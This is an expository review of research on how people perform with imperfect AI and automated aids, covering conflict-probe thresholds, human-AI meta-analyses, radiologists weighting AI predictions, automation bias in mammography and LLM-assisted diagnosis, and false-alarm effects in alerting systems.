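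Signal detection theory also gives a reason to doubt that one threshold could apply to everybody. Suppose an aid has a d′ of 1 and is right 69% of the time, while a person has a d′ of 2 and is right 84% of the time. If the person weighted the two sources optimally, the pair would be right 87% of the time, so the aid would help despite being below the threshold. If the person settled disagreements by coin flip, accuracy would be about 77%, below the person's 84% alone. But someone who was right only 55% of the time alone would gain from the same aid even by flipping a coin. The threshold below which an aid hurts therefore depends on how accurate the person is without it and how well they choose between the two opinions.

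(The similar figure from LabSafety Bench measures how much of a list of hazards a model covers, so the match is a coincidence.)

The FAA wanted a threshold because it was considering showing its conflict probe's predictions on the main radar display. The probe predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, whether two aircraft will come too close to each other, but controllers generally thought it produced too many false alerts. Rein and colleagues hoped to find out how accurate the probe had to be, then check whether it was accurate enough.

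They also had trouble with the second step. FAA engineers had tested the probe on about 17,000 encounters in recorded traffic from the Washington control centre, after changing the flight times to create conflicts. An encounter was any pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically. Most of these pairs were never in danger, and the probe correctly gave no alert. The best version of the probe was right 96% of the time if those cases count as correct answers, but only 19% of the time if none of them count. All the proposed thresholds lie between these two figures, far from both.

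Both figures are correct, but software doesn't help a controller by correctly ignoring two aircraft 24 miles apart. The share of alerts that were real is easier to interpret, and in the best version it was about one in five. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between that share and the benefit people got from an aid, so they couldn't turn it into a criterion. They also noted that most of the studies used novices, who have more room to improve than experienced controllers. They ended without a clear standard. *Separation management human-in-the-loop simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) describes the FAA's later study of alert reliability in a simulation with controllers.

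### When the AI is better than the person

In their first meta-analysis, from 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues tested more directly whether the difference between the person and the AI matters. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. From these they took 370 effect sizes. Each is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, which allowed them to pool experiments with different scoring systems.

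People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In the first section's terms, this is augmentation without synergy.

The average hides a large split:

| | Team against the better of the two |
| --- | --- |
| The person was better than the AI | g = +0.46 |
| The AI was better than the person | g = −0.54 |

When the AI was better, people did much better with it than alone (g = 0.74), but they didn't reach the AI's level. Similarly, people in Bartlett and McCarley's study improved with an aid that would have done better without them.

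In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that someone who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The hotel reviews and bird pictures from the first section fit this explanation. People who spot fake reviews with 55% accuracy are barely better than guessing. They will often be right when the AI is wrong, but mostly by luck, and they can't tell which answers were lucky. People who classify birds with 81% accuracy have knowledge they can compare with the AI's answer, and some idea of when they are using it.

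This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the experiments varied widely. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer to them, made no significant difference on average. The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). For tasks such as writing or making images, the estimate was positive but too uncertain to count as a gain. Most safety work with an AI checker involves decisions, so the negative estimate is the relevant one here.

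The loss may also depend on which years of studies one includes. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. That could have meant newer systems or better experiments were removing the problem.

The October 2026 update suggests otherwise. It covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier analysis. Across 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, Vaccaro and colleagues again found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

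Part of the earlier picture changed. People gained a lot from AI when the AI was stronger than they were, but there was no comparable gain when the person was stronger. If that holds up, a skilled person can't count on the kind of benefit seen with the bird pictures. Explanations, which had made no difference in the first analysis, were now associated with larger gains over people alone, as was giving the person and the AI different parts of the work. These associations come from very different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as ideas to test.

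Another reason for caution is that AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI from a different model family checked more, but the researchers acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors. The basic pattern is believable because the earlier analysis found it without this method, but the finer comparisons need checking by hand.

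Neither analysis measures safety directly. They pool accuracy with other outcomes, which in the update include speed and creative quality.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

The study of 227 radiologists mentioned in the first section examines what goes wrong in these decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists past chest X-rays from Stanford's hospitals, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The radiologists gave their own probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

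The AI, CheXpert, used only the X-ray. Before starting, the radiologists learned how accurate it was and looked at 50 examples of its output. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues judged both the radiologists and the AI against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. This measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong, but the main results held under several other standards.

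Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but on average it brought their estimates no closer to the specialists'. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average deviation from the specialists' verdict by 4%. The radiologists therefore knew something useful that the AI didn't, and a perfect combination of the two would have beaten either alone.

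The AI had no effect on average because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a very low probability of disease, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also did better with it when they had been unsure, but worse when they had already been confident, and usually right, that the disease was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information. In simplified form:

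log-odds of disease = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. Someone who combined the information correctly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count the AI's evidence only where it added to what she already knew. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the correct weight.

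Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 10%, and the AI provides evidence that should multiply the odds by nine, raising the probability to 50%. With the estimated weights, she ends up at about 20%. Judging by their decisions, radiologists in the study typically treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which implies recommending follow-up once the probability passes one third. A radiologist using that threshold would therefore not recommend follow-up for this patient, even though the correct probability is high enough to justify it.

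Giving the AI's prediction too little weight can waste a good prediction, but it can't by itself make a radiologist worse off, because she still adjusts her judgement in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm came from also treating the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading, when both were based on the same X-ray.

A radiologist might see a shadow and estimate a 40% chance of disease, while the AI estimates 30%. Because 30% would be high for an average patient, she takes it as another sign of disease and raises her estimate. But the AI's estimate was based on the same shadow and was lower than hers, so she should probably have lowered her own. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that radiologists had reason to move in the wrong direction like this in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases the AI made their estimates worse. In another 25%, they moved in the right direction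 but not too far, and their estimates improved by more than twice as much as the others had worsened. In the remaining half, where they could overshoot, their estimates got slightly worse, leaving almost no overall effect.

This is the shared-error problem from the previous section, but here it affects the person's reasoning as well as the number of cases both miss. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire. If they gave its predictions more weight while still counting the same evidence twice, they would make larger mistakes in the cases where it already misleads them.

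Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should decide each case if radiologists kept making these errors. The best policy gave nearly every case to either the AI or an unassisted radiologist, and very few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. The AI alone was the best choice when it predicted with high confidence that disease was absent, and radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain. If missing a disease did enough harm, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's help. If radiologists had combined the information correctly, the best policy would have shown them the AI's prediction far more often.

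I would not want to build a hospital's policy on this calculation alone. It considers one condition at a time, uses an AI from 2019 and assumes that radiologists don't learn from working with it. Results also varied a lot between radiologists. 48% of them improved with the AI, but neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted which ones would. A 2026 paper by Daniel Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

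## Complacency and wrong advice

On average, the radiologists in the chest X-ray study gave the AI too little weight, but people can also give a machine too much. When the machine is wrong, they may make a mistake they would have avoided on their own. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a radiologist clears a scan because the software didn't mark the tumour. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when the software rates a harmless cyst as probable cancer and the radiologist orders a biopsy.

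Two habits lead to these errors. Automation complacency means checking too little because one expects the machine to catch problems. Automation bias means giving a machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence. Complacency mostly causes omission errors, while automation bias can cause either kind. For example, it can cause an omission when a radiologist notices a shadow but dismisses it because the software didn't mark it.

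### Why people stop checking

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute both habits to how people divide their attention. People with little else to do can usually check a machine and still do their other work. When several tasks compete, they take attention from the one that a machine already seems to be handling. In a 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants flew the aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They often overlooked the system's failures, especially if it had been consistently reliable. People who had only the engines to watch did much better.

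A long run of correct performance makes the problem worse. Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one seems safer. Even a mediocre machine can produce such a run if the problem it looks for is rare. The AI in the first section's example misses 30% of diseased scans, but 900 of the 903 scans it leaves unflagged are healthy. A radiologist who never looked at an unflagged scan would probably get through 200 scans without missing any disease.

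Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and practice didn't remove it. That makes sense if attention is the cause. Expertise helps a radiologist interpret a scan, but it doesn't give her more time to look at it, and she may have seen the software be right thousands of times. Expertise should help more against a wrong recommendation, because she can compare it with the scan.

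A missed problem doesn't prove complacency, because people who use a good aid as well as possible will still miss some problems. To demonstrate complacency, researchers have to measure how much people check and work out how much they should have checked, but most experiments measure only the errors.

### Cancers that the software didn't mark

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what happens when screening software fails to mark a cancer. The software, R2 ImageChecker, marked suspicious areas of a mammogram. An earlier British trial with 50 readers had found that the software made no significant difference to their average performance. But the software had missed only about 16 cancers in that trial, too few to show how readers behaved when it failed.

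Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 with cancer, chosen so that the software failed on 20 of the cancers. It marked only the wrong areas in 11 of these and nothing in the other 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the cases with the software's marks. Nobody told them that it would miss far more cancers than before. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. Because the cases might simply have been hard, Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other readers to read them without the software.

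| Cancers | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

The cases were hard. Six experienced readers later reviewed the films knowing where the cancers were, and Alberdi and colleagues concluded from their answers that six of the cancers were probably invisible. Even when those six cancers were excluded, readers with the software recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

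The top row of the table makes this weaker evidence of omission errors than it seems, because readers with the software also recalled fewer of the cancers that it had marked correctly. That difference was not statistically significant, but if it were real, the software would have made readers less accurate even when it marked a cancer correctly. Alberdi and colleagues planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with the software may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. They also recalled fewer healthy women, 10% against 14%.

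Signal detection theory helps separate these explanations. The readers with the software had a higher criterion (0.62 against 0.31) and a slightly lower d′ (1.3 against 1.5), so much of the difference was that they were less willing to recall. On the same scale, the gap between the groups was about 0.4 standard deviations for correctly marked cancers, 0.3 for those marked in the wrong place and 0.7 for unmarked ones. A general reluctance to recall could explain the two smaller gaps but does not seem to fully explain the largest, although this is based on only nine cancers.

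Readers may have stopped searching too early, or they may have seen the abnormality and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. Alberdi and colleagues think both could have happened. In earlier evaluations, the software had placed an average of about two marks per case, so a mammogram with no marks was unusual, and readers had some reason to find it reassuring. In the original trial, readers using the software made better decisions about healthy women whose mammograms had left them unsure, but the same reassurance would be harmful when the woman had cancer.

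Some readers didn't notice how badly the software was doing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

A later analysis of the original trial, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), suggests that skill may not protect readers. It found that the software helped 44 of the 50 readers slightly, raising their recall of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. But the six readers who were best at telling cancers from healthy cases recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers when they used it. That is about 32 correct decisions gained and 13 lost, so a small benefit spread over many readers could outweigh a large loss for a few.

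This finding needs some caution because Povyakalo and colleagues set the boundaries between groups after looking at the data. Readers chosen because they did well without the software would probably also do a little worse on any other set of readings. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this mattered much, because a reader's overall skill was not significantly related to the share of cancers they found.

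### Where readers look

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues found a similar result using newer software and eye-tracking cameras. They tested ten readers from the British screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the participants read the cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The 60 cases in the final analysis included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On those cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the AI.

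Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, explains this fall by the eye-tracking results, but the changes in gaze were small. When reading the missed cancers with the AI, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. Differences of 4% to 6% seem unlikely to have cut sensitivity nearly in half. The readers may well have looked at many of the tumours and decided that they were harmless.

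Every reader also did the AI-assisted reading second, so any other change over the six weeks could have affected the results. On healthy scans that the AI wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, when it should have fallen if readers had simply followed the AI. Readers may have become less willing to recall anyone, as in the 2004 study, or the AI's scores may have reassured them. On one healthy mammogram, the AI marked three areas with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something for recall fell from six to two.

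### Wrong ratings and wrong diagnoses

A suggested rating gives a radiologist more to follow than a missing mark does. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

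Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and average experience of each group:

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
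| Very experienced (5) | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggested rating was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of these cases wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a rating that was too high, an error that could send healthy women for unnecessary tests. They rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own ability at two, so following it may have seemed sensible.

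The experiment shows clearly that wrong suggestions are worse than right ones. It can't show how much worse they are than no suggestion, because nobody rated the images without the supposed AI. The wrong suggestions lowered the very experienced radiologists' accuracy by about 30 percentage points if they would have been right 75% of the time alone, but by only about 15 if they would have been right 60% of the time. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always change what happens to the patient. Five people are too few to say precisely how much a decade of experience helps.

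Language models can mislead doctors too, even those who have learned about the models' weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately added errors to three of the six recommendations.

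Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones. These averages differ by 11.6 points, but the paper reports a difference of 14.0.

Both figures can be correct. The 11.6 is one average subtracted from the other. The 14.0 is an adjusted difference from a statistical model that accounts for other influences on the scores, such as differences between physicians or cases. If the physicians who received wrong advice were slightly stronger, for instance, simple subtraction would understate the harm. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference is 8.3 to 19.7 points, which includes the simple difference. Adjustment also increased the difference in how often physicians put the correct diagnosis first, from 14.4 points to 18.3.

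These averages also understate the harm from wrong recommendations, because half of the recommendations in the altered group were still correct. If physicians in both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the full 11.6-point difference came from the three altered ones, a loss of about 23 points on each. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the loss was about 33 points for each wrong recommendation that a physician consulted.

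The trial was small, and its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover. Six people could matter in a study of this size if they dropped out for reasons related to the advice they received. Still, the result is hard to dismiss, since the participants had both training in AI and the freedom to ignore it. (The same team later ran a second trial, to test a remedy.)

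But neither group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT made these physicians better or worse overall. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with different physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 American-style attending physicians and residents in that trial diagnosed up to six cases, with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference.

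The model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it, so those who had it apparently ignored much of its good advice. Physicians can therefore follow a model's wrong advice and still gain little from its correct advice.

### The lumberjack effect

If people check a reliable machine less, they may be worse prepared when it fails. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The idea is that as automation takes over more of a job, people perform better while it works and worse when it fails.

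The main evidence comes from 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it did more at a given stage of the work or also handled later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation. Higher degrees of automation went with better performance in normal operation (an average rank correlation of 0.51), but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). The losses seemed most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to recommending actions.

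The evidence that using more automation worsens performance after a breakdown is much weaker than the evidence for automation's benefit. Only nine of the experiments measured how well people did the main task after a breakdown. In five of them, people did worse after using more automation. In the other four, they did no worse, and in one of these they did moderately better. The effect is therefore a tendency that designers should look out for, though some systems seem to avoid it.

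These experiments also studied automation that stopped working, which people can usually notice. But an AI that overlooks a tumour shows the same blank screen as one that has correctly found nothing. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared an aid that stops giving advice with one that gives wrong advice. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process control system. Some had an aid that was right on several trials in a row before its first failure, when it gave either no advice or a wrong diagnosis. Others never had an aid.

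When the aid was right, it made people faster and more accurate. When it gave no advice, they took longer and were somewhat less accurate. When it gave a wrong diagnosis, their accuracy fell much further. Wickens and colleagues concluded that wrong advice is a more serious failure than missing advice. That seems right for an aid expected to give advice on every case. The conclusion is less reassuring for a background checker, because people can't tell whether its silence means there is no problem or that it missed one, so they have no reason to slow down.

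Testing people on an aid's first failure after a perfect run is also close to a worst case, because they have had good reason to trust the aid and no chance to learn how it fails. The result shows how large the loss can be, but people who have already seen a few failures may cope better.

### What planted errors measure

Experiments with planted errors show how much harm a wrong recommendation does. An assistant's net effect also depends on how often it is wrong and how much people gain when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying figures from the mammography ratings directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

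Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone, 82% of the time after correct advice and 45% of the time after wrong advice. Correct advice gains her 7 percentage points and wrong advice costs her 30. If p is the share of advice that is wrong, then:

net effect = (1 − p) × 7 − p × 30

| Share of advice that is wrong | Gain from correct advice | Loss from wrong advice | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
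| 2% | 6.9 points | 0.6 points | +6.3 points |
| 10% | 6.3 points | 3.0 points | +3.3 points |
| 19% | 5.7 points | 5.7 points | 0 |
| 30%, as in the 40 test mammograms | 4.9 points | 9.0 points | −4.1 points |
| 50%, as in the altered ChatGPT group | 3.5 points | 15.0 points | −11.5 points |

The gain and loss cancel out when p = 7 ÷ (7 + 30), or about 19%. Each wrong recommendation does the same harm in every row, but the assistant is clearly useful at the top of the table and harmful at the bottom.

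The doctor's accuracy without AI matters just as much. Her accuracy with correct and wrong advice is close to that of the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but the 75% for her accuracy without AI is invented, because nobody measured it. If she were right 80% of the time alone, the assistant would start to lower her accuracy once 5% of its advice was wrong. If she were right only 65% of the time, that threshold would rise to 46%.

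Because of the lumberjack effect, the loss per error may grow as the assistant gets better, but only up to a limit. If the assistant were wrong only 2% of the time and the doctor got every one of those cases wrong, she would lose 1.5 points and gain 6.9. She would still do better than with an assistant that was wrong 10% of the time and made her lose 30 points per error. For the better assistant to do more harm than good, the errors it caused would have to be about 4.6 times as harmful as the ones it prevented. That could happen in a power plant, where a rare failure may be a disaster, but it is less likely when the errors are ordinary misdiagnoses.

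For a rare disease, the same calculation has to be done separately for the diseased cases, as in the earlier formula for the system's miss rate. In the eye-tracking study, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those fell by 32 percentage points. Readers would have had to gain about 17 points on the cancers the AI found to make up for that loss. If the AI had missed only 10% of cancers, with the same drop in sensitivity on those, a gain of 3.6 points would have been enough. But readers may already find most of the cancers that the AI finds. If they find 90% of them without help, they can gain at most 10 points. With the same 32-point drop, an AI that misses more than 24% of cancers will then do net harm however well readers use its correct marks.

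All of this assumes that a planted error does the same harm as a real one, which may not be true. Real errors probably occur more often on difficult cases, where the doctor might have been wrong anyway, so they could do less harm than planted ones. But participants who see a wrong suggestion every few cases may become suspicious, while a doctor whose assistant is wrong once a month may not, so each real error could do more harm.

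AI support looks less harmful in studies that don't focus on the AI's failures. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists were more accurate with AI support and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. Hall (2025) reports in *Mammography Study* that 12 radiologists read 150 screening mammograms. Their AUC, a measure of how well they ranked cancers above healthy scans, was 4% higher with the AI, but the sensitivity and specificity of their decisions didn't change.

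## False alarms and ignored warnings

An assistant can also make work less safe by warning too often. People who have checked many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings, including the true ones.

If a hazard is rare, even an accurate assistant gives mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 cases are dangerous, and that an assistant flags 90% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the harmless ones. It gives 90 true warnings and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its warnings are true. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. If p is the share of cases that are dangerous, s the sensitivity and q the false alarm rate, then:

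share of warnings that are true = s·p ÷ [s·p + q·(1 − p)]

The share of warnings that are true is low because there are 99 harmless cases for every dangerous one. If only one case in 1,000 were dangerous, the share would fall below 2%. With one dangerous case in 100, the assistant could flag no more than 0.9% of harmless cases for half its warnings to be true.

Such a warning is still worth checking, because the chance of danger is 15% after a warning, compared with 1% overall and about 0.1% when there is no warning.

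### Setting the threshold

Most detectors give each case a score and warn when the score passes a threshold. The threshold works like a person's response criterion. The table shows what would happen if the designer of the assistant above moved the threshold without improving the detector (d′ stays at 2.9).

| False alarm rate | Hazards flagged (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900 harmless cases) | Warnings that are true |
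| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 43 | 10 | 81% |
| 1% | 73 | 99 | 42% |
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 20% | 98 | 1,980 | 5% |

Each step down the table adds more false alarms per additional hazard found than the step before. When the false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the assistant finds 29 more hazards, with about 3 additional false alarms for each. When the rate rises from 5% to 20%, it finds only 8 more hazards, with about 180 additional false alarms for each.

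Designers usually choose a low threshold because they expect a miss to do more harm than a false alarm. 180 false alarms might be acceptable to prevent an explosion if people treated every warning the same way, but they respond differently to an assistant that is usually wrong.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm. Compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance on silence means not checking because the assistant gave no warning. In the earlier formula for the system's miss rate, poor compliance raises f, the share of flagged hazards that people miss anyway, and too much reliance on silence raises u, the share of unflagged hazards that they miss.

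One would expect false alarms to make people less likely to act on an alarm, and misses to make them less likely to assume that silence means nothing is wrong. Someone who doesn't trust the silence may catch more of the assistant's misses, but has less attention left for other work.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* by tracking the eyes of student pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots inspected targets through a camera while watching gauges for system failures. Some had no help with the gauges, and others had a sound alert that was either perfect or right about 60% of the time. One of the imperfect alerts erred mostly by giving false alarms, and the other mostly by missing failures.

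| Alert | Time until pilots looked at the gauges | Failures detected when busy | Share of gaze on the gauges when not busy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19 seconds | 92% | 13% |
| Perfect | 4.5 seconds | 100% | 6% |
| Mostly false alarms | 16 seconds | 42% | 11% |
| Mostly misses | 4 seconds | 58% | 19% |

When the alert tended to miss failures, pilots looked at the gauges as soon as it sounded, but they spent more time watching the gauges when it was silent. When the alert tended to give false alarms, pilots took about as long to look as those who had no alert. After looking, they spent about another 7.5 seconds making sure the failure was real.

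The study had only 39 pilots, with ten failures each, so the exact percentages could easily be wrong. The harm from imperfect alerts also depended on workload. When the pilots weren't busy, they found every failure, and even these alerts helped them respond faster.

The false alarms led pilots to look at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect alert did, an effect that Meyer's distinction does not predict. The alert that gave false alarms rarely missed a failure, so pilots using it could have mostly ignored the gauges while it was silent.

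Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, looked for this effect in a more controlled experiment. They had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while checking whether a gauge had left its safe range. The gauge failed in 40 of each student's 80 scored trials. One alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. Another never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

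The misses didn't affect compliance, since students responded just as fast to the alarm that missed failures as to a perfect one. The false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance on the alarm's silence. Students with the false alarms were slower to report failures and worse at detecting them (a d′ of 2.0, against 3.0 for students with no alarm). They also did worse at the joystick task before any alarm sounded, apparently because they kept checking a gauge they could have left alone.

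Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people come to distrust the whole system instead of just its warnings. The interruptions may also have disrupted the joystick task. Students responded more slowly, which counts against a third explanation, that they looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. Looking early would have been sensible, because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and was wrong in almost half of those, but it should have made their responses faster.

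"Compliance" and "reliance on silence" are useful names for two kinds of behaviour, but the two are probably not fully separate. Dixon and colleagues say their result doesn't show whether the behaviours come from one mental process or two.

### When more false alarms helped

A different experiment supports a low threshold. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a joystick task while watching a display of nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to report any that would come within three miles. An alert helped them but was wrong about a quarter of the time.

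In one experiment, the alert gave as many false alarms as misses. In another, with 12 new pilots, it gave four false alarms for every miss. The pilots who got more false alarms were much better at telling dangerous aircraft from harmless ones (a d′ of 3.4 against 1.9), and their joystick errors were about 11% smaller. Fewer misses seem to have let them trust that no alert meant no danger and concentrate on the joystick.

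The improvement in d′ is suspiciously large. The two alerts were almost equally accurate, and Wickens and Colcombe admit they can't fully explain it. Pilots in the second experiment sometimes responded more slowly, which gave them longer to see where an aircraft was going. The comparison is also between two separate experiments with 12 people each, so some of the improvement may come from differences between the two groups of pilots.

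This result is hard to reconcile with the drone study, where most alerts were also true but pilots still responded slowly. One difference is that half the aircraft on the traffic display were dangerous, so pilots had a constant reason to look at it. The drone's gauges failed about once per flight, often while the pilot was busy with something else, so monitoring them was more like watching for a rare hazard.

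About 70% of the alerts in the four-to-one condition were true, but Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to rare hazards. Their alert flagged 91% of dangerous aircraft and 47% of harmless ones, so if only 1% of aircraft had been dangerous, about 2% of its warnings would have been true. A ratio of false alarms to misses is therefore of little use in judging a warning system unless one also knows how common the hazard is.

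Whether an imperfect aid helps also depends on how well people do without it. In another drone simulation, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (*Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 2006) found that an aid with only 60% reliability improved performance at spotting military targets that were very hard to see. But performance got worse when the aid was prone to false alarms and they told people to prioritize the task it was helping with.

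### Cardiac arrest on the telephone

The best-known field test of these ideas took place at Copenhagen's emergency call centre in 2018 and 2019. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says, send an ambulance and explain how to give chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that analysed call audio and could display an alert when it detected a possible cardiac arrest.

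The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 (0.7%) concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest.

| | Dispatchers | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly left unflagged | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

When the model detected a possible cardiac arrest, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests (296 of 318) when they saw the alert and 90.5% (304 of 336) when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dispatchers who saw the alerts were no faster to recognise an arrest and not significantly more likely to give instructions for chest compressions.

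Blomberg and colleagues mainly blame poor compliance, and say they should have trained the dispatchers better. Some evidence supports this. Dispatchers who saw an alert took another 20 seconds on average to recognise the arrest. When the alert stayed hidden, they took 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared. Dispatchers who saw an alert therefore seem to have carried on with the call much as they would have without it. Since more than 80% of the alerts were false, they had some reason to wait and hear more.

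But the trial also left little room for improvement, because it counted only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help. Even perfect compliance could have added only 9.5 percentage points, yet Blomberg and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of 10. Given the number of arrests in each group, the real effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The trial therefore didn't show a benefit, but it doesn't rule out a worthwhile one.

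There may have been so little room for improvement because the dispatchers and the model found the same calls difficult. Dispatchers missed 22.5% of all arrests but only 9.5% of those that the model had silently flagged. If their errors had been independent of the model's, these two figures would have been about equal. The comparison is rough because the sets of calls differ somewhat, but it suggests that the model mostly found the arrests that were already easy to recognise.

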